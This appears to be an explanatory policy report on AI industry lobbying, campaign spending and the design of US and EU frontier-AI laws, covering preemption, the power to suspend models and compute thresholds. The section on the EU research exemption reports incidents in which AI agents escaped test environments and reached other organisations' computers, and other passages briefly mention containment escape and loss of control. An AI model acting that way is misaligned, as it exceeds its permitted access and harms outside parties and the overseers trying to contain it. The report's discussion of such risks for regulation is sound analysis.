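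The total is a poor measure of how much capture there is. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that the researchers and their colleagues had gathered while discussing capture, and the other 75 were Reuters stories published around major AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI law. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group but only 3 per cent of the second, so the results depended heavily on which articles were chosen. Two people read each article separately. They picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and agreed on none for 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

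The two studies also define capture differently. Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public. Birhane and colleagues count the tactics, whether or not they work. They would include a company's exaggerated claims about what its product can do even if every legislator ignored them. They describe their study as descriptive and interpretive and do not claim to measure the extent of capture, so its value is as a catalogue of tactics.

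*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) tested one of the channels more directly. US agencies usually have to invite public comments before they issue a rule, and a well-funded company could try to overwhelm officials with technical evidence. The paper analyzed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, using language models to extract and classify the sources they cited. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than others of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

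This counts against the idea that companies dominate the public record with their own science. It is weaker evidence about influence, because an official may give more weight to a one-page comment from OpenAI than to a university's comment with forty footnotes. Tran and colleagues also cite research on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that when agencies referred to public comments, they left the binding text unchanged about two thirds of the time. If comments often change little, companies may prefer to make their case in private meetings, which the study could not observe.

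### How much do they spend on lobbying?

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. That was 22 per cent more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

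The older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than the AI labs. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, as Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. In the first half of the year, Google spent around $6.5 million and Microsoft around $5 million, while Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Google's and Microsoft's spending had barely changed from earlier years, while Anthropic's had nearly tripled and OpenAI's had nearly doubled. Google, Meta and Microsoft also lobby about much besides AI, so the totals don't show how much they spend on AI rules.

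The published counts of lobbying spending don't quite match. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, put the two developers' combined second-quarter spending at $3.17 million and reported that Anthropic alone had outspent Nvidia. POGO's percentages imply that all three companies together spent about $6.1 million that quarter. That would leave nearly $3 million for Nvidia, more than Anthropic could have spent. The two counts may treat payments to outside lobbying firms differently. Both show spending at or rising towards a record.

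These sums are tiny for companies of this size. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, so a rule that raised their combined value by 0.01 per cent would gain their owners about $200 million. As Kang found for energy companies, lobbying can be a good investment even if it almost never changes the result. The growth in spending therefore shows that developers expect important decisions in Washington, not that they are getting their way.

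### Two networks with opposite aims

Only four of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 named donations and gifts as an important way to influence regulation, though another correctly expected them to become one. A *super PAC* is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The first big one devoted to AI, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. Its main backers are Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

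Leading the Future wants a single national framework for AI that would override state rules, and it campaigns against legislators who push for tougher rules. Its supporters argue that fifty sets of state rules would slow development and help China (Stan 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). The group says any federal law will need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore a broad coalition. By autumn 2026 it had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans.

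AI developers now commonly argue that regulation would help China catch up with the US. OpenAI and Google both used versions of this argument in submissions to the US government in March 2025. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri replies that the gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so any lead gained by dropping safety rules would soon disappear. A company could answer that a shrinking lead makes delay more dangerous. The disagreement is partly about how much safety rules slow developers down, which neither side has measured well.

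Public First, a network started a few months after Leading the Future to counter it, says it supports tighter regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic has also given millions to a nonprofit group associated with the network, on condition that the money not be spent on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that, ahead of the 2026 elections, AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. That total includes money from donors linked to OpenAI and donors linked to Anthropic, and some of it funded opposite sides of the same election, although the report presents the donors as one small group buying the policies it wants.

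### The Bores primary

That election was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, on 23 June 2026. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator and former technology worker who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for frontier developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a softened version in December 2025. Leading the Future attacked Bores, and Public First's network supported him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, CBS News reported in *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*.

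Press accounts of the spending differ. On the day of the vote, Janssen (2026), in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, presented the money as an attempt to defeat Bores. hashmag.gr's *Ο πόλεμος μεσολάβησης των 27 εκατομμυρίων δολαρίων για τον Άλεξ Μπόρες*, a Greek report on the result, described a $27 million proxy war that had ended in a draw. The firmest figure is in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which used Federal Election Commission records and reported that the two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, including the money spent to help Bores. The $27 million figure probably includes spending by other groups.

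It is hard to say whether the spending caused Bores's defeat. Lasher had once worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman who held the seat, and the crowded field also included Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy. Both sides spent millions of dollars, so some of the advertising must have cancelled out. Leading the Future may also have cared less about this one seat than about showing other legislators what could happen to them. If that deterred any legislator from proposing an AI bill, there will be no record of it.

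The campaign also provoked opposition. In *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, says he began donating after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising because he didn't want industry money to silence candidates. AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections by October. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI staff revolted.

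The two networks spent $50.7 million across all the primaries, about 42 per cent of it on the Bores race. They then largely withdrew. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, and the larger network spent modestly and mostly in safe seats. Leading the Future could have afforded more, since it had over $31 million left at the end of June. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI and its data centres had become. If the groups expect their support to embarrass candidates, they have lost much of their power to reward them. Sledge's count was published five days before the vote on 3 November, so it leaves out any last-minute spending.

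### What did companies get from Europe's AI Act?

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated uses of AI, such as hiring or policing, and hardly mentioned general-purpose models. When legislators began to consider adding them, OpenAI argued in a 2022 paper to EU officials that a model like GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. On this view, most duties should fall on the companies that use a model in those ways. Google and Microsoft made similar arguments. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he withdrew the remark within days.

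The European Parliament nevertheless voted in June 2023 to make developers of all foundation models assess and reduce the models' risks. The strongest resistance then came from Mistral, a much smaller French company founded that spring. It argued that the law should regulate products, not the underlying models, and that heavy duties would hurt European firms trying to catch up with American ones. Its lobbyists included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had become an adviser and shareholder. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules.

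They did not get this. The final law requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to raise this threshold and widen an exemption for open-source models. The final law exempts open models from some of the paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk.

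The lobbying therefore seems to have narrowed the law without stopping it. The duty to assess and reduce risks, which Parliament had wanted for every foundation model, now covers only the most powerful. This change also suited governments that wanted a national AI champion, and they might have demanded it even if Mistral had not lobbied. Industry had more access to the Commission than other groups did. One interviewee said that 77 per cent of senior Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. In February 2024, two months after the political deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and released its best model without making it open. Some members of the European Parliament complained that the argument about European independence had misled them.

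Companies had another chance to influence the rules when the EU wrote a code of practice explaining how to comply with them. According to an analysis cited by Birhane and colleagues, successive drafts weakened the code until protections for human rights became optional. Even so, Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed.

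### What did they get from California?

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophes such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The early version would also have created a new state agency and let the attorney general sue a developer over poor precautions before any harm occurred.

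Developers wanted different things from Wiener:

- **OpenAI** opposed the bill. It argued that the federal government should set rules for frontier models, and that a state law would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.
- **Meta** opposed it because it might make a developer liable for what other people did with an open model. Google opposed it too.
- **Anthropic** offered to support the bill if Wiener dropped the new agency and most enforcement before harm occurred. It argued that regulators did not yet know enough to prescribe good safety practice, and that liability after a disaster would be a better incentive.
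- **Elon Musk**, the owner of xAI, supported it, saying that governments should regulate AI like any other product that might endanger the public.

In August Wiener removed the agency, limited lawsuits brought before any harm had occurred, and made other changes. He credited Anthropic with several of them. Few cases show a developer's influence on the text of an AI law so clearly. The amendments weakened the bill but won qualified support from Anthropic, which told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though it was not certain. OpenAI, Meta and Google still opposed the bill.

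The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. It is uncertain how much the opponents' lobbying influenced him. He also heard from prominent Democrats in Congress who opposed the bill, and from actors, AI scientists and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies who supported it. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost and would miss smaller ones used in dangerous settings, though none of the large developers had asked for a law covering more models.

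Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It drew on advice from an expert group that Newsom had set up after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
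| Safety plan | Publish and follow one, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Publish and follow one |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Reporting safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
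| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, the largest penalty for a first violation fell from about $10 million to $1 million. Wiener's July 2025 draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but he removed that requirement before the final votes. Losing the audits is more serious than the lower penalty, because without them the state has to rely mostly on what developers report about themselves. Technology companies had often called such audits too burdensome, so their opposition probably contributed to the removal.

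Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It said the law would formalize what it and other leading developers already did, and that without a legal requirement, competition might tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. This resembles the former staffer's description of a company that wants the law to match its own practice, but it is also a reasonable argument for a minimum standard. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state law if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final text includes only a narrow version of this, which lets the state accept compliance with designated federal rules on reporting incidents. The bill became law even though trade associations opposed it to the end.

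### When rivals and campaigners push back

Developers suffered their clearest defeat in Washington. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had pressed for the ban. Amodei publicly opposed it, as did child-safety groups and many state officials of both parties. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Leading the Future launched the following month.

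The side with far more money lost that fight. Safety groups and donors had already spent $48 million on elections by October 2026, when Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Much of the opposition to lax rules comes from inside the industry, either from Anthropic or from researchers who disagree with their employers. That opposition is less dependable than it looks, because Anthropic may change its position and the researchers may leave. Relying on insiders also gives Anthropic a larger part in making the case for regulation than a regulated company would normally have.

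Developers that want few federal rules have mostly got that outcome. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Congress have introduced at least 99 AI bills in the current session, but that the White House has favoured a voluntary programme in which frontier developers police themselves. Lobbying may explain only part of this. Baumgartner and colleagues found that existing policy usually survives and that the administration's position matters more than money, and President Trump's administration came to office opposed to AI regulation. The voluntary programme has not protected developers from every agency. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent security incidents.

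AI developers are least likely to check each other's influence on regulation when they agree on an issue. OpenAI and Anthropic have backed different bills and their leaders have funded opposing campaigns, but both companies say they would prefer one federal standard for frontier models to a different law in each state.

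## Can an early AI law block stricter ones later?

A single federal standard for AI could be a *floor*, a minimum that states may exceed, or a *ceiling*, which forbids them to go further. A ceiling is the most obvious way for an early law to block later ones. A law can also do this by requiring so much proof of danger that officials can rarely stop a model, by leaving every update to Congress, or by defining its subject in terms that soon go out of date. These problems differ in who would have to act to undo them.

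### Three proposals in five months

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the blueprint's central idea as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Two days later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, 2026). The draft's rules for frontier developers closely follow those of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

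The two sponsors then developed the frontier rules into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees that day, with no further action by early September. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

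Anthropic wrote the third text. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of advanced models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. Quartz (2026) reported that the company also wanted state rules to stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposal. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices, and critics accused the company of asking for too little.

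| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models | Laws on disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports | Much the same as the FRONTIER Act, plus state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
| How long | Three years | No expiry date | Until Congress changes the law |
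| Outside evaluators | A federal agency licenses them | The Commerce Department licenses them | They certify themselves |
| Stopping a dangerous model | No clear power to make a developer act on an audit | The commerce secretary can order it | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
| Updating the rules | An agency writes detailed rules and recommends new definitions | An agency writes detailed rules, and can raise the thresholds but not lower them | No agency can set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |

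### What a ceiling would cover

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but Bullock, who works at the research group LawAI, thinks its preemption would make it do more harm than good. Bullock first objects to the phrase "specifically regulating". No earlier preemption law uses it, so nobody can be sure how courts would read it.

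Courts have usually judged a state law by its effect rather than its stated subject. The Supreme Court held that federal law displaced California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs, because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which states may not regulate in that way. By the same reasoning, a state law about how companies offer chatbots to children might be displaced if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. Bullock thinks the draft would also displace a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

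He worries more about the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, and he fears that Congress might lock in a 2026 framework "indefinitely". That fear goes further than the text, because states would regain their powers after three years unless Congress acted. Developers would then have to persuade Congress to renew the ban. Baumgartner and colleagues found that the side seeking change, as developers would be, usually loses. Even without renewal, the ban would last three years, which is a long time in this industry.

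The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower but permanent. States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: telling people about catastrophic risks, having outsiders check the developer, and reporting incidents. They could still pass general laws, regulate the use of AI, protect children, and decide what their own agencies buy.

This would still allow some strict state rules. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. That duty does not clearly fall into any of the three areas, so a state could probably still impose it, but it could not impose the bill's annual audits. A developer might argue that the ban is wider, because the clause protecting state rules on the use of AI covers only rules that put no substantive obligations on training, evaluation or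 release.

The word "new" is also ambiguous, since it might exempt existing state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office suggests that the sponsors did not intend this, because it names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law they were targeting.

If the sponsors' reading is right, the bill would create a gap between preemption and the new federal requirements. The preemption clause would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish a federal safety framework. The most demanding assessments would begin up to a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first evaluator able to do them. If the department never licensed one, those assessments would never begin, though a simpler yearly audit would still take effect. An early draft of the 2016 chemicals law would have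 created a similar gap.

Only Congress could repeal a permanent federal limit on how strict state AI laws can be, and that would normally take 60 votes in the Senate. A court could interpret the limit narrowly.

### Why anyone would want a ceiling

Supporters want developers to face one set of rules. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Obernolte promises developers "clear rules of the road". This benefit is small so far for frontier developers, because the disclosure rules in the three state laws are nearly identical. California allows 15 days to report most incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, so a company that reports within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. The case for uniformity would be stronger if two states ordered incompatible tests.

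Bullock's better argument is that the federal government can do things that states can't. Illinois requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but its law gives no agency explicit power to write those standards, and developers choose and pay the auditors. California's law lets a company comply by publishing a vague safety plan, as he says xAI has done. The Commerce Department could require better plans and license the auditors. But this is an argument for a federal law, and a federal floor that states could exceed would provide the same expertise.

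Companies also want protection from arbitrary government action. On 12 June 2026, for example, the Trump administration used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from everyone. Bullock takes no position on whether the danger justified the order, but he objects that officials improvised it under powers designed for other purposes and gave Anthropic no due process.

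The FRONTIER Act would require every federal official, including the president, to follow a set procedure when restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That procedure would be a real protection. However, the order against Fable 5 came from the federal government, so it is a reason to limit federal officials but not to displace state law.

A federal AI bill may need to preempt state law in order to pass. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply to critics of the leaked draft from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that some members of Congress are very reluctant to vote for AI legislation that doesn't constrain regulation somewhere. He also pointed out that federal law already displaces state rules on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices.

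If Cimino is right about Congress, the realistic alternative to a ceiling may be no federal law at all. Bullock would accept Congress displacing state laws on audits, disclosure and incident reports if it also enacted strong federal rules on all three. The FRONTIER Act comes close to doing this, so one of the main remaining objections to it is that it has no expiry date.

### Proving that a model is dangerous

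The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft set almost the same threshold for a catastrophe: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. They differ on who decides and what happens to the model before that decision.

Under the FRONTIER Act:

1. The commerce secretary can suspend a model on a preliminary finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days.
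2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, where the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The secretary must decide within 30 days.
3. The secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in court, where a judge may overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

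Anthropic's draft would make the Commerce Department go to court before blocking a model. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

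The standard of proof matters most when the evidence is uncertain, as it usually is before a disaster. Suppose experts see a one in ten chance that a model will soon help someone kill 1,000 people, which is 100 deaths on average, twice the threshold. A judge who required the disaster to be more likely than not would leave the model available, while one who considered both the size of the harm and its probability might block it.

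Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, though he agreed that the requirements for using it must not be so strict that nobody can meet them. He wanted courts to act as quickly as possible on urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, answered that a workplace accident does limited harm, while losing control of an AI system might be permanent. He added that the workplace safety law lets a court issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer.

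It is unclear how much power the government would lose. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would bar every other agency and official from suspending a model, but Cimino said it would not replace national security powers or export controls. If Stanciuc is right, the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, as Hashim and Calvin believe.

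The FRONTIER Act has the opposite risk. An official could take a company's product off the market for weeks on a preliminary finding, and the courts could hear only constitutional objections until there was a final order. A government that favoured one developer could use this power against that developer's rivals.

Only Congress could amend a burden of proof it had written into law, but judges could make that burden lighter or heavier through interpretation. The 1991 asbestos ruling made the EPA's burden heavier.

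### Who may update the standards

Hashim finds Anthropic's draft "remarkably rigid". Under it, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Since the draft would also displace state laws, only Congress could make the rules stricter. Bullock expects evaluators who need no licence to compete by offering developers the cheapest and least troublesome audits. But Hashim thinks the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research.

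The draft also seems inconsistent with Anthropic's statement, when it endorsed SB 53 a year earlier, that "Regulators should have the ability to update rules as needed". Mowshowitz thinks the company now worries more about what the government might do to it than about the government being too weak to control everyone else. That seems plausible, since the Fable 5 order came only four months before the leak.

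Cimino answered that the draft turned only some of Anthropic's ideas into legal language, and that the company had always wanted Congress to override state safety laws only in return for a "very strong federal standard". He conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to make clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. This would be a substantial change, because a state could then tighten evaluator standards without waiting for Congress. Mowshowitz understood that a company might ask for less than it wants, but still objected that Anthropic had offered lawmakers such a weak starting point.

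In November the company's chief executive asked for much more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a set of principles for AI legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five:

- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement
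- pacing the frontier as a whole

Cimino had said in October that Anthropic was still working out whether and how its ideas on pacing could become law. If Congress had already passed the leaked draft, it would have had to pass a second law to add a speed limit, because no agency could have added one.

The FRONTIER Act gives a new under secretary of commerce much more freedom. The under secretary must review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and can revoke an evaluator's licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for licensing evaluators instead of writing technical standards into law.

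The agency still could not change some parts of the bill. The bill treats a developer's precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and only Congress could replace that test with a stricter one. The agency could also choose to leave its own rules weak for years. Bullock notes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally seemed sceptical of concerns about AI safety. But the next administration could tighten those rules without a new law.

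### The compute threshold

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York, Illinois and both federal bills use the same threshold. Legislators chose compute because it tends to rise with capability and because developers can estimate it before training begins.

Many researchers expected such thresholds to catch too many models. Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI also concluded that regulators would have to handle many models or keep raising the threshold.

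Anthropic revealed the opposite problem in 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and many had used considerably less.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act add up the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Anthropic's figures also include that later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Most of the company's 2026 models therefore still seem to fall below the threshold in the legal definition of a frontier model.

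These laws probably still cover Anthropic. A company counts as a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold, and a reply to the same post noted that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded it. But the laws require safety reports only for models above the threshold, although many developers also publish reports on their other models. A company that kept every model below 10²⁶ would have none of a frontier developer's duties, however capable its models were.

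The problem will grow if training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train this year, and better methods cut that amount by two thirds each year. Next year it would take about 6.7 × 10²⁵, and a developer could build it without meeting the definition. Developers that keep spending more on training will still cross the threshold, but smaller companies that later build the same capability may not.

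*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended that regulators update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. Under the FRONTIER Act, the thresholds should cover the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of better algorithms, but the under secretary could only "increase" them. If the under secretary found that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations was dangerous, they would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

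States might not be able to fill the gap either. The bill's ban on state incident reporting covers any "AI model", not just frontier models. Its bans on state disclosure and audit rules may be narrower, because they concern "catastrophic risks", which the bill defines as risks from frontier models. A court might therefore let states regulate disclosure for models too small for the federal rules, but not require incident reports about them.

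Replacing compute with another single number would create new gaps. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers set common limits partly by *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect later reinforcement learning, so a law that relied on it alone would miss whatever a model learned from that training.

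California's SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend new definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The EU's AI Act is more flexible because the European Commission can raise or lower its compute threshold unless the Parliament or the member states object. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. The EU threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, so it probably covers some Claude models that SB 53 misses.

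### Delay and the research exemption in Europe

Legislators can loosen the AI Act as well as tighten it. Its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until August 2028, partly because the technical standards that companies would need were late. The original law exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. If that cut-off date moves with the rules, a delay would let companies bring more systems to market under the exemption.

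The dispute over research is about what the law covers. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The exemption protects universities and lets companies experiment, and it made sense when most people expected the danger to begin with a model's release. But some of the most worrying incidents of 2026 happened before release, when AI agents got out of their test environments and reached other organisations' computers.

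Lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers such a test. A developer can argue that it was still researching an unreleased model. Others can reply that a test is no longer confined to a laboratory once an agent acts on other people's computers. The Commission can publish its own interpretation, but the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision. Changing the exemption would require a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both the Parliament and the member states.

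American legislators, writing later, avoided this gap. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, and the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development as well as its release.

### Can a weak first law lead to a stronger one?

Supporters of modest laws argue that a legislature has to start somewhere. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state AI bills up to June 2026 and finds that the most demanding ones failed, while modest ones that resembled industry practice became law. If the only alternative is no law, a weak one may be worth having for the reporting systems and expertise it creates.

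California's SB 53, passed in 2025, became the model for stricter proposals within about a year, although many safety advocates had considered it too weak. It did not require outside audits. In 2026 Illinois passed a similar law that did, and Obernolte and Trahan then proposed audits by federally licensed evaluators. Bullock notes that the Great American AI Act copied some of SB 53's disclosure rules almost word for word.

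But a first law can also be weakened later. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recounts how the US Justice Department joined a lawsuit against it in 2026. The state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a court blocked the law three days later. Colorado's legislature then replaced it with one that required less of businesses. This happened without a federal preemption law, so rejecting preemption does not guarantee that state rules will survive.

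Illinois could go beyond California's SB 53 and require audits because a California law doesn't bind other states. A federal law barring stricter state rules would have prevented this, and Congress would have had one fewer working example to copy. State laws were also largely what pushed Congress to strengthen the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which was a weak first step.

A weak federal law could be a useful start if an agency had the power to tighten it, or if the states got their powers back on a fixed date. The FRONTIER Act gives an agency some power to tighten it but sets no date for returning the states' powers. Adding an expiry date to its preemption clause and letting the agency lower its thresholds would fix much of this. Neither change would impose a new duty on any developer when the law took effect.

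## Can developers' own practices and expertise become the standard?

Even if states kept their powers and agencies could update the rules, officials would still have to decide what good safety practice is, and most of the examples they can copy come from the developers. A developer's practice can therefore become hard to replace even if no law prevents changing it, because legislators write it into statutes, auditors learn to check it, and many of the people who could design something better work for the companies that use it.

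Clark and Hadfield (2020) argued in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* that public rulemaking is much slower than AI progress, but that industry standard-setting leaves most of the power with companies that have a conflict of interest. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic.

### Companies that write their own rules

Frontier developers began publishing safety frameworks in 2023. A typical framework names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and commits the company to test for them and add protections if a model crosses a set level. At first nobody outside the company could enforce these commitments. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change.

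Since even a vague plan can satisfy SB 53, a company takes a legal risk by making specific promises. If one developer promises an outside test before every release, another promises only to consider one, and both skip the test, only the first has broken its plan. The law also requires developers to describe how they take account of "industry-consensus best practices", so whatever the leading companies do in common becomes a reference point for the rest.

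The vetoed SB 1047 would also have required reasonable care, and courts can find a whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a US case from 1932, two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and each lost a coal barge. Tugs did not generally carry radios, but Judge Learned Hand ruled against the owner, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts can still apply this principle when someone sues after an accident, but a regulator enforcing SB 53 mainly checks whether a company kept its own promises.

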